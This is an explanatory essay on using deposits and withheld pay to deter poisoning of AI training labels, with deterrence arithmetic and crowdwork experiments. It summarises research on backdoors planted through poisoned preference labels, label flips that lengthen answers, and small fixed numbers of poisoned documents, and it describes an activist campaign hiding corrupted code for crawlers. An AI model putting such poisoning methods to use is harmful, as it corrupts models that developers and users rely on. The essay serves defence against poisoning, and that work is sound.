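# Economic penalties for deterring data poisoning of AI training signals

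## How people supply training signals and how these get corrupted

AI developers depend on other people for training signals, the data a model learns from. These include text from the public web, worked examples by paid writers, and judgements about which of two answers is better. Data poisoning is the deliberate supply of corrupted signals to change what a model learns, and the developer may well be paying the person who does it.

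Economic penalties are one proposed way to deter data poisoning. A contributor, meaning a person or organisation that supplies training signals, pays a deposit or agrees to receive part of their pay later, and loses that money if the developer can show that the signals were corrupt. Whether this deters anyone depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. The chance of getting caught depends on how signals get from the contributor into a model and what corrupt signals look like when they arrive.

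### From one choice to a trained model

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, holds about 160,800 training comparisons and a smaller set for testing. In one test item, a user asks why Lucifer is known as the "morning star". One response explains that people came to associate the Devil with the planet Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning. The other claims that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. An annotator (a contributor who labels data) picks the first response.

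She produces a preference label, which records the prompt, the two responses and which of them she judged better. Many interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on training with human feedback, describes scales of up to eight points, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, which developers reduce to a binary choice before training. He also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so a valid label can favour a bad answer over a worse one.

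The annotator probably works through a vendor. According to Lambert, the developer and the vendor agree on long written instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000, and developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems.

The developer next trains a reward model on the labels. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out one number, a score for the response. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

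$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose the Venus response currently scores 2 and the planet response 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators would choose the Venus response.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label moves the gap in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1, that probability is 0.27 for a label favoring the Venus response, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a label favoring the planet response, which narrows it. A flipped label therefore changes the gap about 2.7 times as much as an ordinary one, because the model had given it a lower probability.

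There are two common routes from here to the finished model. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores while keeping it fairly close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the labelled pairs, making the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. On either route, a label's effect spreads well beyond its own prompt, because training picks up whatever the Venus response has in common with other winners and applies it to questions no annotator saw. Developers pay for labels because of this wider effect, but it also means that a corrupt label can do harm on prompts very different from its own.

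### Four causes of a wrong label

Suppose the record shows the planet response as the winner, but most careful annotators following the instructions would have chosen differently. The label is wrong in that sense, and the error could have at least four different causes.

The annotator may have carelessly clicked without reading, or she may have read both responses and honestly preferred the short, direct one, though most people would prefer the other.

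Strategic exaggeration is a less obvious form of corruption. Suppose an annotator thinks models' responses are too long and knows that her colleagues reward length. On an eight-point scale where 8 is the strongest preference for the shorter response, she believes the right answer is 6, while her nine colleagues average 4. If she reports 6, the average of the ten is 4.2. If she reports 8, it is 4.4, which is closer to what she wants. If the developer records only which response she prefers, the same motive leads her to choose the shorter one even when she thinks the longer one is better. Nobody has bribed her, and she may believe she is improving the model, but she is no longer reporting her judgement of each pair.

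The fourth way training signals get corrupted is deliberate poisoning. Someone supplies labels, for money or out of conviction, to make the finished model behave in a particular way.

Research on poisoning usually distinguishes only between random noise and deliberate attack. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, contrast the random noise of annotation errors and limited expertise with an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. But innocent noise is not always random. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists systematic differences between annotators among its ordinary causes, alongside hard tasks and a shortage of experts. Honest annotators also disagree often. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators on about 63% of comparisons,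 and that 50 newly recruited annotators matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. A developer who treated every departure from the recorded label as suspicious would therefore suspect many honest annotators.

The four causes look alike because the training record contains only the annotator's choice between two texts, not the reason for it. Over hundreds of labels, careless errors tend to scatter, and gold questions (tasks whose answer the buyer already knows) detect them fairly well. The other three causes all produce labels that lean the same way on the same sort of question, so a sincere minority, an exaggerator and a poisoner with a modest aim could hand in identical files. Yang and colleagues assume that the developer cannot tell which labels somebody flipped. Their defence removes the pairs whose reversal could change the model most, whoever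 labelled them, which means losing some honest data.

In one experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs that a reward model scored furthest apart or those it scored closest together. In the smaller of his two reward models, reversing the clear cases changed 23% of judgements, while reversing the close cases changed 40%. Honest annotators presumably also disagree most on close cases, so corruption seems to do the most damage where a developer has the weakest grounds for imposing a financial penalty.

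### How little corruption is enough

If an outsider bribes 100 of 10,000 annotators, everyone labels the same amount, and the bribed annotators corrupt all their labels, then 1% of the labels are bad. Whether 1% is a lot depends on what the outsider wants and on how much of the data a contributor controls.

Much of the evidence concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger word or phrase. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early study of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, now mostly of historical interest because the models are old. Corrupting 0.5% of the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, about 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the behaviour through PPO into the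 finished language model was much harder and took around 5%, though less was enough when training ran for longer or the attack covered one narrow topic. The attacker can no longer choose or label the responses during PPO, which seems to protect the model somewhat.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, set a much-quoted pair of figures side by side: 0.5% of the data is enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, against at least 4% through PPO. The PPO figure goes back to Rando and Tramèr, so this was not a fresh contest between the two methods. Selection matters as well. The 0.5% consisted of pairs that the experimenters had picked for their influence on training, with the help of a model they had already trained on clean data. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data,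 0.5% of selected pairs produced a rating of 3.42, while the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced 2.26. It took 4% of random pairs to reach 3.43. In other words, DPO with random poisoning needs about as much as PPO does. (Rando and Tramèr had also tried picking the most harmful conversations when poisoning their reward model, and gained almost nothing by it.)

Without a trigger, an attacker must poison a much larger share of the data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model more harmful across the board, poisoning 25% of the pairs, chosen selectively, had roughly the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. A hundred bribed annotators in 10,000 are only 1% of the workforce, far below either share.

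Attacks with more modest aims are easier. RankPoison, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *RLHFPoison*, makes a model write longer answers, which cost more to run, and leaves its safety behaviour intact. It only changes which response the label favours. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, repeated the attack on three models and two large preference datasets, flipping 5% of the labels and training with DPO. Average answer length rose by between 25% and 163%. They then tried to get the same effect with fewer flips. They needed 8% to 30% fewer, although on HH-RLHF the effect also weakened, from 55% longer answers to 27% longer for the smallest model. The reduction in flips was greater on the larger dataset, so its size helped the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues argue that the most realistic attacker is an annotator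 who can only change labels, which is probably right for a paid workforce. However, their attacker could see the whole labelled dataset, while a real annotator sees only her own queue.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the widest survey of models, *PoisonBench*, which tested 21 of them with DPO. In one test they altered 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs so that the model would mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, after a trigger phrase. Averaged over four names, mentions rose by 0.67 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model. In a second test they altered 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback, to make answers worse after the trigger. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, and honesty scores by 12 at most. Larger models were safer in some families and more vulnerable in others. The first test involved rewriting responses as well as choosing between them, so its results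 apply more to contributors who write examples than to annotators who only pick.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the attack's effect rose roughly linearly with that share. There was no obvious threshold below which a developer could safely ignore poisoning.

These figures are all percentages, but the absolute number of poisoned examples may matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the standard amount of data for its size, between 6 and 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250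 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models on example answers, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

If that pattern carries over to preference labels, hiring more people to dilute the bad labels offers little protection, because 1% of a larger dataset contains more bad labels. But it may not carry over. Souly and colleagues tested documents and example answers, not comparisons, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Further training on clean data weakened another of their backdoors, and they did not test whether any of them would survive the later training that commercial models go through. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites theoretical work in which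 an attacker who adds new comparisons to a preference dataset may need many of them.

The evidence is therefore mixed on whether the 100 bribed annotators would succeed, and a developer could reasonably hope they would fail but could not count on it. Their 1% exceeds the 0.5% that damaged a reward model in the presence of a trigger, and the 0.5% that planted a backdoor through DPO when the attacker could pick the pairs. But it is below the roughly 4% that random poisoning needed and the 5% of labels that Kusaka and colleagues started from.

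### Why overall quality figures give little warning

A reward model can lose little accuracy even when many of its training labels are wrong, so a developer may not notice that a dataset is corrupted. Wu reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the HH-RLHF training labels at random, trained reward models on them, and measured how often the models agreed with the labels on 8,552 unaltered test pairs. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, its accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

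The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the Venus response to the Lucifer question, reversing a random 10% of their labels leaves about 68 in its favour. The score gap that best fits the labels shrinks from 1 to roughly 0.8, but accuracy doesn't reflect this damage because it depends only on which response scores higher, and that is still the Venus response. Wu measured the gap and found that on average it halved once 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and once 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion.

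A smaller gap makes a reward model worse at selecting answers. Wu generated 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. As corruption rose, a clean reward model scored the selected answers steadily lower, and at 50% corruption they were no better than answers picked at random. The corrupted model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so anyone watching those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

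Deliberate poisoning can be even harder to notice, because a backdoor does not change how the model responds to ordinary prompts. Rando and Tramèr's reward models kept their accuracy on clean test data even when 10% of the training data was poisoned. Statistical tests can detect corruption that an overall accuracy figure misses. In Wu's study, comparing several trained models reliably detected 10% corruption, but this required a model trained on labels known to be clean, which a developer with a contaminated dataset does not have.

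Annotators may not notice changes to their own choices either. Wu's study draws on choice blindness, a finding from psychology that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected. He had 50 people from the crowdwork site Prolific compare pairs of responses. On four of each person's 20 trials, he showed the rejected response on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them why. Participants raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps. The person who had chosen the Venus response praised the planet response as specific and accurate. Wu's page showed one response at a time, whereas working annotation tools often show both, so annotators may well miss fewer swaps in practice.

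This result is awkward for a penalty scheme because a software fault or a dishonest intermediary could reverse an annotator's labels without her noticing, and if asked about one later, she might defend a choice she never made. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The bug had gone unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, and no contributor was to blame.

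### Who is within reach of a penalty

Penalties require a relationship in which the person or company supplying the data has something to lose. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models, generally through vendors with contracts. An annotator can lose an account, a work history and earnings that the vendor has yet to pay out, and the vendor can lose a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Customers already use this leverage. Lambert writes that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

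Ordinary users who click on the better of two chatbot answers are harder to penalize. The developer owes them no money that it could withhold, so it can usually only ignore their clicks or close their accounts, if they have them.

Developers have no hold over the people who write web pages. They collect text with crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically, and typically know nothing about who wrote a page or why. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report by the technology site The Register on Poison Fountain, a campaign activists began in January 2026 to exploit this openly. The campaign asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages for crawlers to find. The data reportedly consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On the campaign's website, the activists call machine intelligence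 a threat to the human species and say they aim to damage it. An unnamed insider told The Register that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. It is unclear how many site owners have joined or whether developers simply filter the material out.

A deposit would not stop these people, because they have asked the developer for no money and signed nothing. They also act from conviction, so losing some pay would probably not deter them anyway. The developer has to rely instead on filtering and on choosing carefully which sites it copies. The evidence that poisoning takes little effort is also strongest for web text, since the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues went into the kind of training data that crawlers collect. Deposits and withheld pay can protect the labels and examples that a developer buys, but not the larger pool of text that it copies from the web.

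## How large a penalty must be to deter

A penalty deters corruption if an annotator who takes a bribe ends up worse off, on average, than one who refuses it. The size of the penalty needed depends on how much she could gain by cheating and how much cheating raises her chance of being penalized.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an annotator who cares only about her average earnings is paid w to label a batch. Labelling it properly costs her c in time and effort. If the developer penalises her, she loses her deposit, any wages the developer still owes her, and future work, worth L in total. An honest annotator loses L during the batch with probability α (the false-penalty rate), and a corrupt one with probability β (the detection rate). Both rates depend on the developer's checks, which a later section covers. Corrupting the batch brings her an outside gain g, such as a bribe, and may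 also save her effort worth s.

If she is honest, she can expect to end the batch with

$$w - c - \alpha L$$

and if she is corrupt, with

$$w + g - (c - s) - \beta L$$

Honesty pays when the first amount is larger. Pay and the cost of effort appear in both, so they cancel, leaving (β − α)L > g + s. As long as β is larger than α, dividing by the difference gives the smallest penalty that deters:

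$$L > \frac{g + s}{\beta - \alpha}$$

Because the wage w has dropped out, a pay rise helps deter poisoning only if the annotator would lose the extra money when penalised. The future work she would lose also counts towards L, but only by the amount it pays above her next best job. If she earns $500 a batch and could earn $450 elsewhere, closing her account costs her $50 a batch.

If β equals α, honest and corrupt annotators lose the same amount on average, however large the penalty, so corrupt annotators come out ahead by the full amount of the bribe. If β is smaller than α, raising the penalty makes honesty less attractive. This could happen with a check that penalises disagreement with the majority, because an honest annotator with unusual tastes might fail it more often than a poisoner who flips a few labels and copies the majority on the rest.

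### The bribed annotators

Suppose 10,000 annotators each earn $500 per batch, and an outsider offers 100 of them $200 per batch to flip 10% of their labels. If everyone labels the same amount, that corrupts 0.1% of the data. Let α be 0.01 and β be 0.28. The bribed annotators save no effort, because they still have to read a pair to know which way to flip it. The penalty must therefore exceed

$$\frac{200}{0.28 - 0.01} \approx 741$$

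dollars. The developer could reach that figure by withholding the $500 for the batch and taking a deposit of a little over $241.

An honest annotator then expects to lose 1% of $741, or about $7.41 per batch. Her pay must rise by that much, or she would do better in a job with the same pay and no penalty. Across the workforce, this adds about $74,000 to a wage bill of $5 million. The developer recovers most of it if it keeps the money that honest annotators forfeit, but it then profits from its own mistakes.

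If the detection rate β halves to 0.14, the minimum penalty rises to about $1,538 and the honest annotator's expected loss to $15.38. Both more than double because the false-penalty rate stays the same. If β were 0.02, the penalty would have to exceed $20,000.

If the bribe is $20,000 per batch and β is back at 0.28, the penalty must exceed about $74,074. An honest annotator then expects to lose $741 on a batch that pays her $500. The developer would have to pay her more than $1,240 per batch to leave her as well off as she was before the penalty.

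These figures assume that a bribed annotator keeps the bribe even if the developer catches her. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same condition in *OVIG*, a proposal for checking companies that train models on a customer's behalf. In their scheme, a committee reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training, and if any stretch fails, the company loses its fee and some or all of its deposit. They assume that the company collects its private gain from cheating only if the audit misses it, so the condition becomes (β − α)L > s + (1 − β)g. If a briber likewise paid the $200 only for batches that passed inspection, the bribe would be worth $144 on average, and a penalty of about $533 would be enough. Su and colleagues also require the detection rate to exceed the false-penalty rate, which they set at 0.5%.

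### The case for rare, heavy penalties

Checking labels costs money, while threatening a larger fine costs almost nothing. A developer might therefore be tempted to check very little and punish very hard. The classic argument for this is that of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker supposes that people commit an offence when it offers them more expected utility than any other use of their time. He then looks for the policy that minimises the total loss to society,

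$$D(O) + C(p, O) + b\,p\,f\,O$$

where O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment. The factor b is the cost to society of each unit of punishment. It is well above zero for prison but about zero for fines, because a fine only moves money from one person to another.

If offenders are indifferent to risk, they respond only to the product of the probability p and the fine f. Halving the probability and doubling the fine therefore leaves the number of offences and the damage unchanged, while policing costs less. The government can keep repeating this step, so the cheapest policy has a probability close to zero and an enormous fine. Becker thought the case was even stronger for offenders who dislike risk, since a rare, heavy fine deters them more than a frequent, light one with the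 same average cost.

In the running example, a developer could follow this advice by auditing a tenth as many batches. Both rates fall by a factor of ten, β to 0.028 and α to 0.001, and the minimum penalty rises to about $7,407. The honest annotator still expects to lose $7.41, and the developer saves 90% of its auditing costs. But this works only if false penalties become rarer along with the audits. If they come from an automatic rule that the developer runs on every batch, α stays at 0.01. The penalty must then exceed $11,111, and the honest annotator expects to lose $111. Becker's formula does not capture this difference because it has no term for punishing the innocent.

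The honest annotator's expected loss at the minimum penalty is

$$\alpha L = \frac{g + s}{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

so for a given bribe it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. In the running example that ratio is 28, and $200 divided by 27 gives the $7.41. Auditing less often leaves the ratio alone. A developer can raise it by penalising only very bad results, which honest annotators hardly ever produce.

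Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, took this idea to its limit. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the result with a worker whose output is her effort plus noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The employer sees her output but not her effort. It pays a fixed wage if output is above a cutoff and imposes a fixed punishment if it is below. If the employer could see effort directly, the ideal contract would get full effort for a steady wage. Mirrlees proved that the employer can come as close to this as it likes by making the cutoff more lenient and the punishment more severe. An output far out in the lower tail of the bell curve is overwhelming evidence that the worker was slacking. A diligent worker almost never ends up there, so she is willing to sign the contract.

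The table below applies this to annotators, using made-up rates separate from those in the running example. Here, audit scores follow a bell curve, and an annotator who takes the $200 bribe scores one standard deviation lower on average (a measure of how widely honest scores spread). The developer penalises anyone who scores below the cutoff.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below the honest average | α | β | Minimum penalty | Honest annotator's expected loss | Her expected loss if a software fault also ruins 1 batch in 1,000 |
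|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | $586 | $93 | $94 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | $1,472 | $33 | $35 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | $9,346 | $13 | $22 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | about $152,000 | $5 | $157 |

Without software faults, an honest annotator's expected loss falls from $93 to $5 as the penalty grows. The last column accounts for occasional faults that reverse an honest annotator's labels and put her below every cutoff. With the cutoff at four standard deviations, nearly all the honest annotators below it are there because of a fault, and each owes about $152,000. The best cutoff in that column is three standard deviations, where the penalty is still more than 18 times the pay for a batch.

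Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic", partly because the worker can choose only her average performance. Real workers can often see how they are doing and adjust. A salesperson who has already met this month's target may hold back orders for the next. Similarly, an annotator who can guess her own audit score could flip as many labels as the cutoff allows, which is a lot if the cutoff is lenient.

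### What keeps penalties small

Risk aversion, the usual objection to rare, heavy penalties, does not always count against them. Mirrlees's result already allows for a worker who dislikes risk, and Becker argued that such dislike favours severity. But according to the entry *law, public enforcement of* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the added risk itself harms the people who bear it, and that harm can outweigh the savings on enforcement.

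Under a penalty scheme for annotators, honest people bear most of this risk. Suppose an honest annotator has $10,000 in savings and logarithmic utility of wealth, a common textbook assumption. She would pay $7.69 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $741, slightly more than the expected loss of $7.41. She would pay $13.49 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing $7,407, although the expected loss is the same. This difference hardly matters if bribed annotators are equally cautious, because a penalty of about $5,300 would then deter them, and she would pay only about $7.56 to avoid the risk.

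Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders mostly responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and he concluded that offenders tend to like risk. If corrupt annotators resemble them, a rare, heavy penalty is least effective on the people it is meant to deter, and their more cautious colleagues need extra pay to accept the risk of it. Becker recommended moderate values of both probability and punishment for offenders who like risk.

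Limited wealth is a harder constraint. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because she cannot pay more than she has. Suppose the developer can reach only $500 of a bribed annotator's money, her unpaid wages for the batch. Whatever penalty the contract sets, cheating then raises her expected loss by only 0.27 × $500, or $135, which is less than the $200 bribe. The developer would have to raise its detection rate above 0.41 to deter her. Even perfect detection would not deter her if she received a $20,000 bribe in advance and had less than $20,000 to lose.

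Shavell found the problem less severe when people can avoid liability by taking proper care than when they must pay for any harm they cause. Care removes the threat of liability entirely under the first rule, but only makes liability less likely under the second. Penalising annotators for corrupt labelling is therefore better than charging them for whatever the finished model does wrong, provided that careful annotators are safe from penalties.

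A deposit solves part of the problem because it proves that the money exists and gives it to the developer to hold. It resembles rules that require firms in hazardous trades to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can make people more careful but can also shut out those with little money. An annotator who needs the $500 may not have $241 to spare. A deposit large enough to deter the $20,000 bribe would exclude nearly everyone who labels data for a living.

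Differences in wealth also weaken Becker's case for the highest possible fine. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) shows that the best fine is generally below what the richest people own and may be below what most people own. Raising a fine beyond what most people can pay adds no deterrence for them, whereas more frequent checks affect everybody. For annotators, this suggests a modest deposit and a larger auditing budget.

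In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish wrongdoers who cannot pay from those who have money but disappear, two groups that earlier writers tended to treat as one. In the deterrence condition, poverty caps L, while anonymity lowers β, because identifying the corrupt labels does not help if nobody can find the person who supplied them. A deposit helps with anonymity too, since the developer can keep it without finding anyone. But it cannot easily stop the same person from returning under another name, a problem that the later section on deposit systems takes up.

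Large penalties also increase the harm of each false positive. With α at 0.01, about 99 of the 9,900 honest annotators would lose $741 in each batch. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. A vendor's reviewers might likewise dismiss more doubtful cases as L rose, which would lower β.

Honest annotators would probably change how they work too. An annotator who prefers the less popular answer has good reason to report the popular one if seeming out of line could lose them more than a batch's pay. The developer would then lose honest disagreement, which is part of what it was paying for. Holmström warns against strong financial incentives wherever employers can measure only part of what they want. One of his examples is Wells Fargo, where branch managers' sales were tracked daily and some managers opened accounts that customers had never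 asked for.

Finally, a large penalty can drive honest annotators away. In Holmström's model, the contract must offer the worker at least what she could expect elsewhere, so the employer must pay her for any extra risk it puts on her. If the developer set the penalty at $74,074 and left pay at $500, an honest annotator would lose an average of $241 per batch. Most would leave, and the people still willing to sign would include anyone who wanted the job for reasons other than the pay.

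### When the attacker does not want money

The deterrence condition applies to people who weigh gains against losses in money. Su and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone involved is "economically rational" and maximises expected payoff. A state that wants a foreign model to fail, or an activist like those behind Poison Fountain, may not fit that description. A rival company that would willingly lose some money to spoil a competitor's product does not fit it either.

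If such an attacker works through hired annotators, the condition still applies to the annotators, so the attacker must pay each of them more than (β − α)L to take part. With L at $741, that threshold is $200. If the developer doubles L, the attacker can double the bribe. The penalty therefore sets a price on the attack and deters only attackers who are unwilling to pay it.

In blockchain design, the cost of corruption is the least that any attacker must spend to succeed, and the profit from corruption is the most that any attacker could make. If the profit is larger, someone has a reason to attack. The clearest account is *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that backs blockchain systems. It concerns validators, the computer operators who put down deposits and confirm a blockchain's transactions. If a system has N validators, each with a deposit of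 S, and an attack needs a third of them, the cost of corruption is at least N/3 × S, because slashing takes the whole deposit of every validator who takes part.

a16z crypto argues that without slashing, the cost of bribing a blockchain's validators can be close to zero, even if a successful attack would make its currency worthless. Validators who refused the bribe would lose as much in the crash as those who took it, so once enough others have accepted, refusing protects nobody's money and even a tiny bribe is worth taking. A labelling vendor has the same problem if it relies on annotators' fear that everyone would lose their jobs in a scandal. L should therefore include only what an annotator loses through a penalty for her own labels.

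For annotators the calculation also needs a discount. Validators who sign two contradictory messages leave proof of what they did, so they are almost certain to lose their deposits, and honest validators who run their software correctly are almost certain to keep theirs. Evidence about labels is much weaker. The cost of corrupting n annotators is therefore

$$n(\beta - \alpha)L$$

and not n × L. For the 100 bribed annotators it is $20,000 per batch, although they stand to forfeit about $74,000 between them.

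That $20,000 buys only 0.1% of the labels. To plant a backdoor, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 0.5% when they selected which pairs to flip and 4% when they chose pairs at random. If each annotator flips 10% of her labels, reaching 0.5% takes 500 annotators and $100,000 per batch, and reaching 4% takes 4,000 annotators and $800,000. Over six weekly batches, the totals are $600,000 and $4.8 million. The attacker could reach 0.5% with only 50 annotators if they flipped every label, but they would be far easier to catch and would want much larger bribes.

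A larger penalty also costs honest annotators money. Each extra dollar of the penalty, L, adds $27 to the cost of bribing 100 annotators and $99 to the combined expected losses of the 9,900 honest ones. A better detection rate also makes bribery more expensive, without increasing honest annotators' losses.

Whether a cost of $600,000 deters an attacker depends on how much the attacker expects to gain. It would stop a rival that expected $400,000 in sales but not one that expected $1 million, and it is probably trivial for a state. A poisoned model could also harm its users by far more than the attacker gains or all the annotators' deposits are worth. Shavell gives the similar example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the company can never lose more than it owns. A developer that expected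 that much harm from a poisoned model would need defences that work even when the attacker is willing to pay.

An activist who signs up as an annotator herself does not need a bribe. With L at $741 and β at 0.28, she expects to forfeit about $207 per batch, which may seem a small price to someone who believes she is protecting humanity. For her, the split of the $741 between withheld wages and deposit matters. The $500 in withheld wages requires no money in advance, and if she forfeits it, she loses only what the developer would have paid her for poisoned labels. She must pay the $241 deposit in advance with her own money. A group with $50,000 could fund deposits for about 207 such annotators at a time, compared with 67 if the whole $741 were a deposit.

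## What experiments show about penalties and annotators

The deterrence condition assumes that people behave differently when they have money to lose. Experimenters have tested this on paid online workers, but almost always to see whether money makes them more careful and accurate. In the previous section's terms, the experiments measure how workers respond to the effort they could save, s, and not to an outside gain, g, whereas the bribed annotators in the running example save no effort.

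No published experiment seems to have paid annotators to poison their labels and then tested whether a deposit or fine stopped them. Crowdwork researchers write about "malicious" workers, but they mostly mean people who click at random to finish sooner.

### Paying for quality

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, customers can reject a worker's submission. The worker then earns nothing for it, and her approval rating (the share of her work that customers have accepted) falls. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested whether this threat affects how carefully people work. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to find 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. They guaranteed half of the workers payment for finding at least one mistake, and gave the other half no such guarantee. Within each half, some workers could earn a $1 bonus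 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some received an extra $1 whatever they did, and the rest got no bonus.

Among workers with no bonus, those with the promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. Among workers without the promise, those offered the quality bonus found 1.3 more. Removing the risk of losing 50 cents and a good rating therefore made about as much difference as offering a dollar. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers already believe they can lose their ordinary pay if they do bad work. But workers may also have taken the promise to mean that finding one mistake was acceptable, which could explain part of the drop.

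The unconditional dollar also led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes, perhaps because they then had more to lose if the customer rejected their work, which would fit the deterrence condition. But judging by the reported averages, the dollar helped about as much among workers whose pay was safe, so fear of losing it cannot be the whole explanation.

Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks and found that quality bonuses helped only on those where workers who spent longer did better. Some preference labeling tasks are probably like this, such as choosing between two long technical answers. On others, annotators have different tastes, and paying them to try harder will not produce a more correct label.

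Earlier results were mixed. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes in 2011, and most made little difference. According to Ho and colleagues, four of the schemes tied money to quality. Each scheme presented the money as either a reward for good work or a punishment for bad work, and measured quality either objectively or by agreement with other workers' answers. Only punishing disagreement produced results clearly different from the control group's. One success in four is weak evidence that punishment works better than reward. The bonuses were also only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents, so workers may not have thought them worth the extra effort.

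In a 2011 experiment that Ho and colleagues count among the successes, Christopher Harris asked Mechanical Turk workers to screen 48 résumés for three management jobs. He compared their choices with those of a recruitment director, who had rated 17 of the résumés as suitable. About 100 workers started under each payment scheme.

| Pay per résumé | Suitable résumés that workers found | Workers' selections that were suitable |
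|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 33% | 47% |
| 6 cents, plus 3 for agreeing with the expert | 67% | 82% |
| 6 cents, minus 3 for disagreeing | 54% | 68% |
| 6 cents, plus 6 for agreeing; minus 3 per disagreement if they disagreed on more than half | 78% | 82% |

The penalty helped, but a bonus of the same size helped more. The comparison is not quite fair, because a worker who always agreed with the expert earned 9 cents per résumé under the bonus and 6 under the penalty, and higher pay alone can improve work.

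Harris also ran a version in which workers rated each résumé from 1 to 5. Workers threatened with a penalty gave ratings closer to the average, which he attributed to caution. If annotators reacted the same way on an eight-point preference scale, the developer would lose information about which preferences were strong.

Harris never cut anyone's pay. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), the experimenters also warned people labelling images that poor results on gold questions would exclude them from future tasks, but blocked nobody during the experiment. Such short experiments measure the effect of a threat, whereas annotators who work for the same vendor for six weeks have time to find out whether it carries out its threats.

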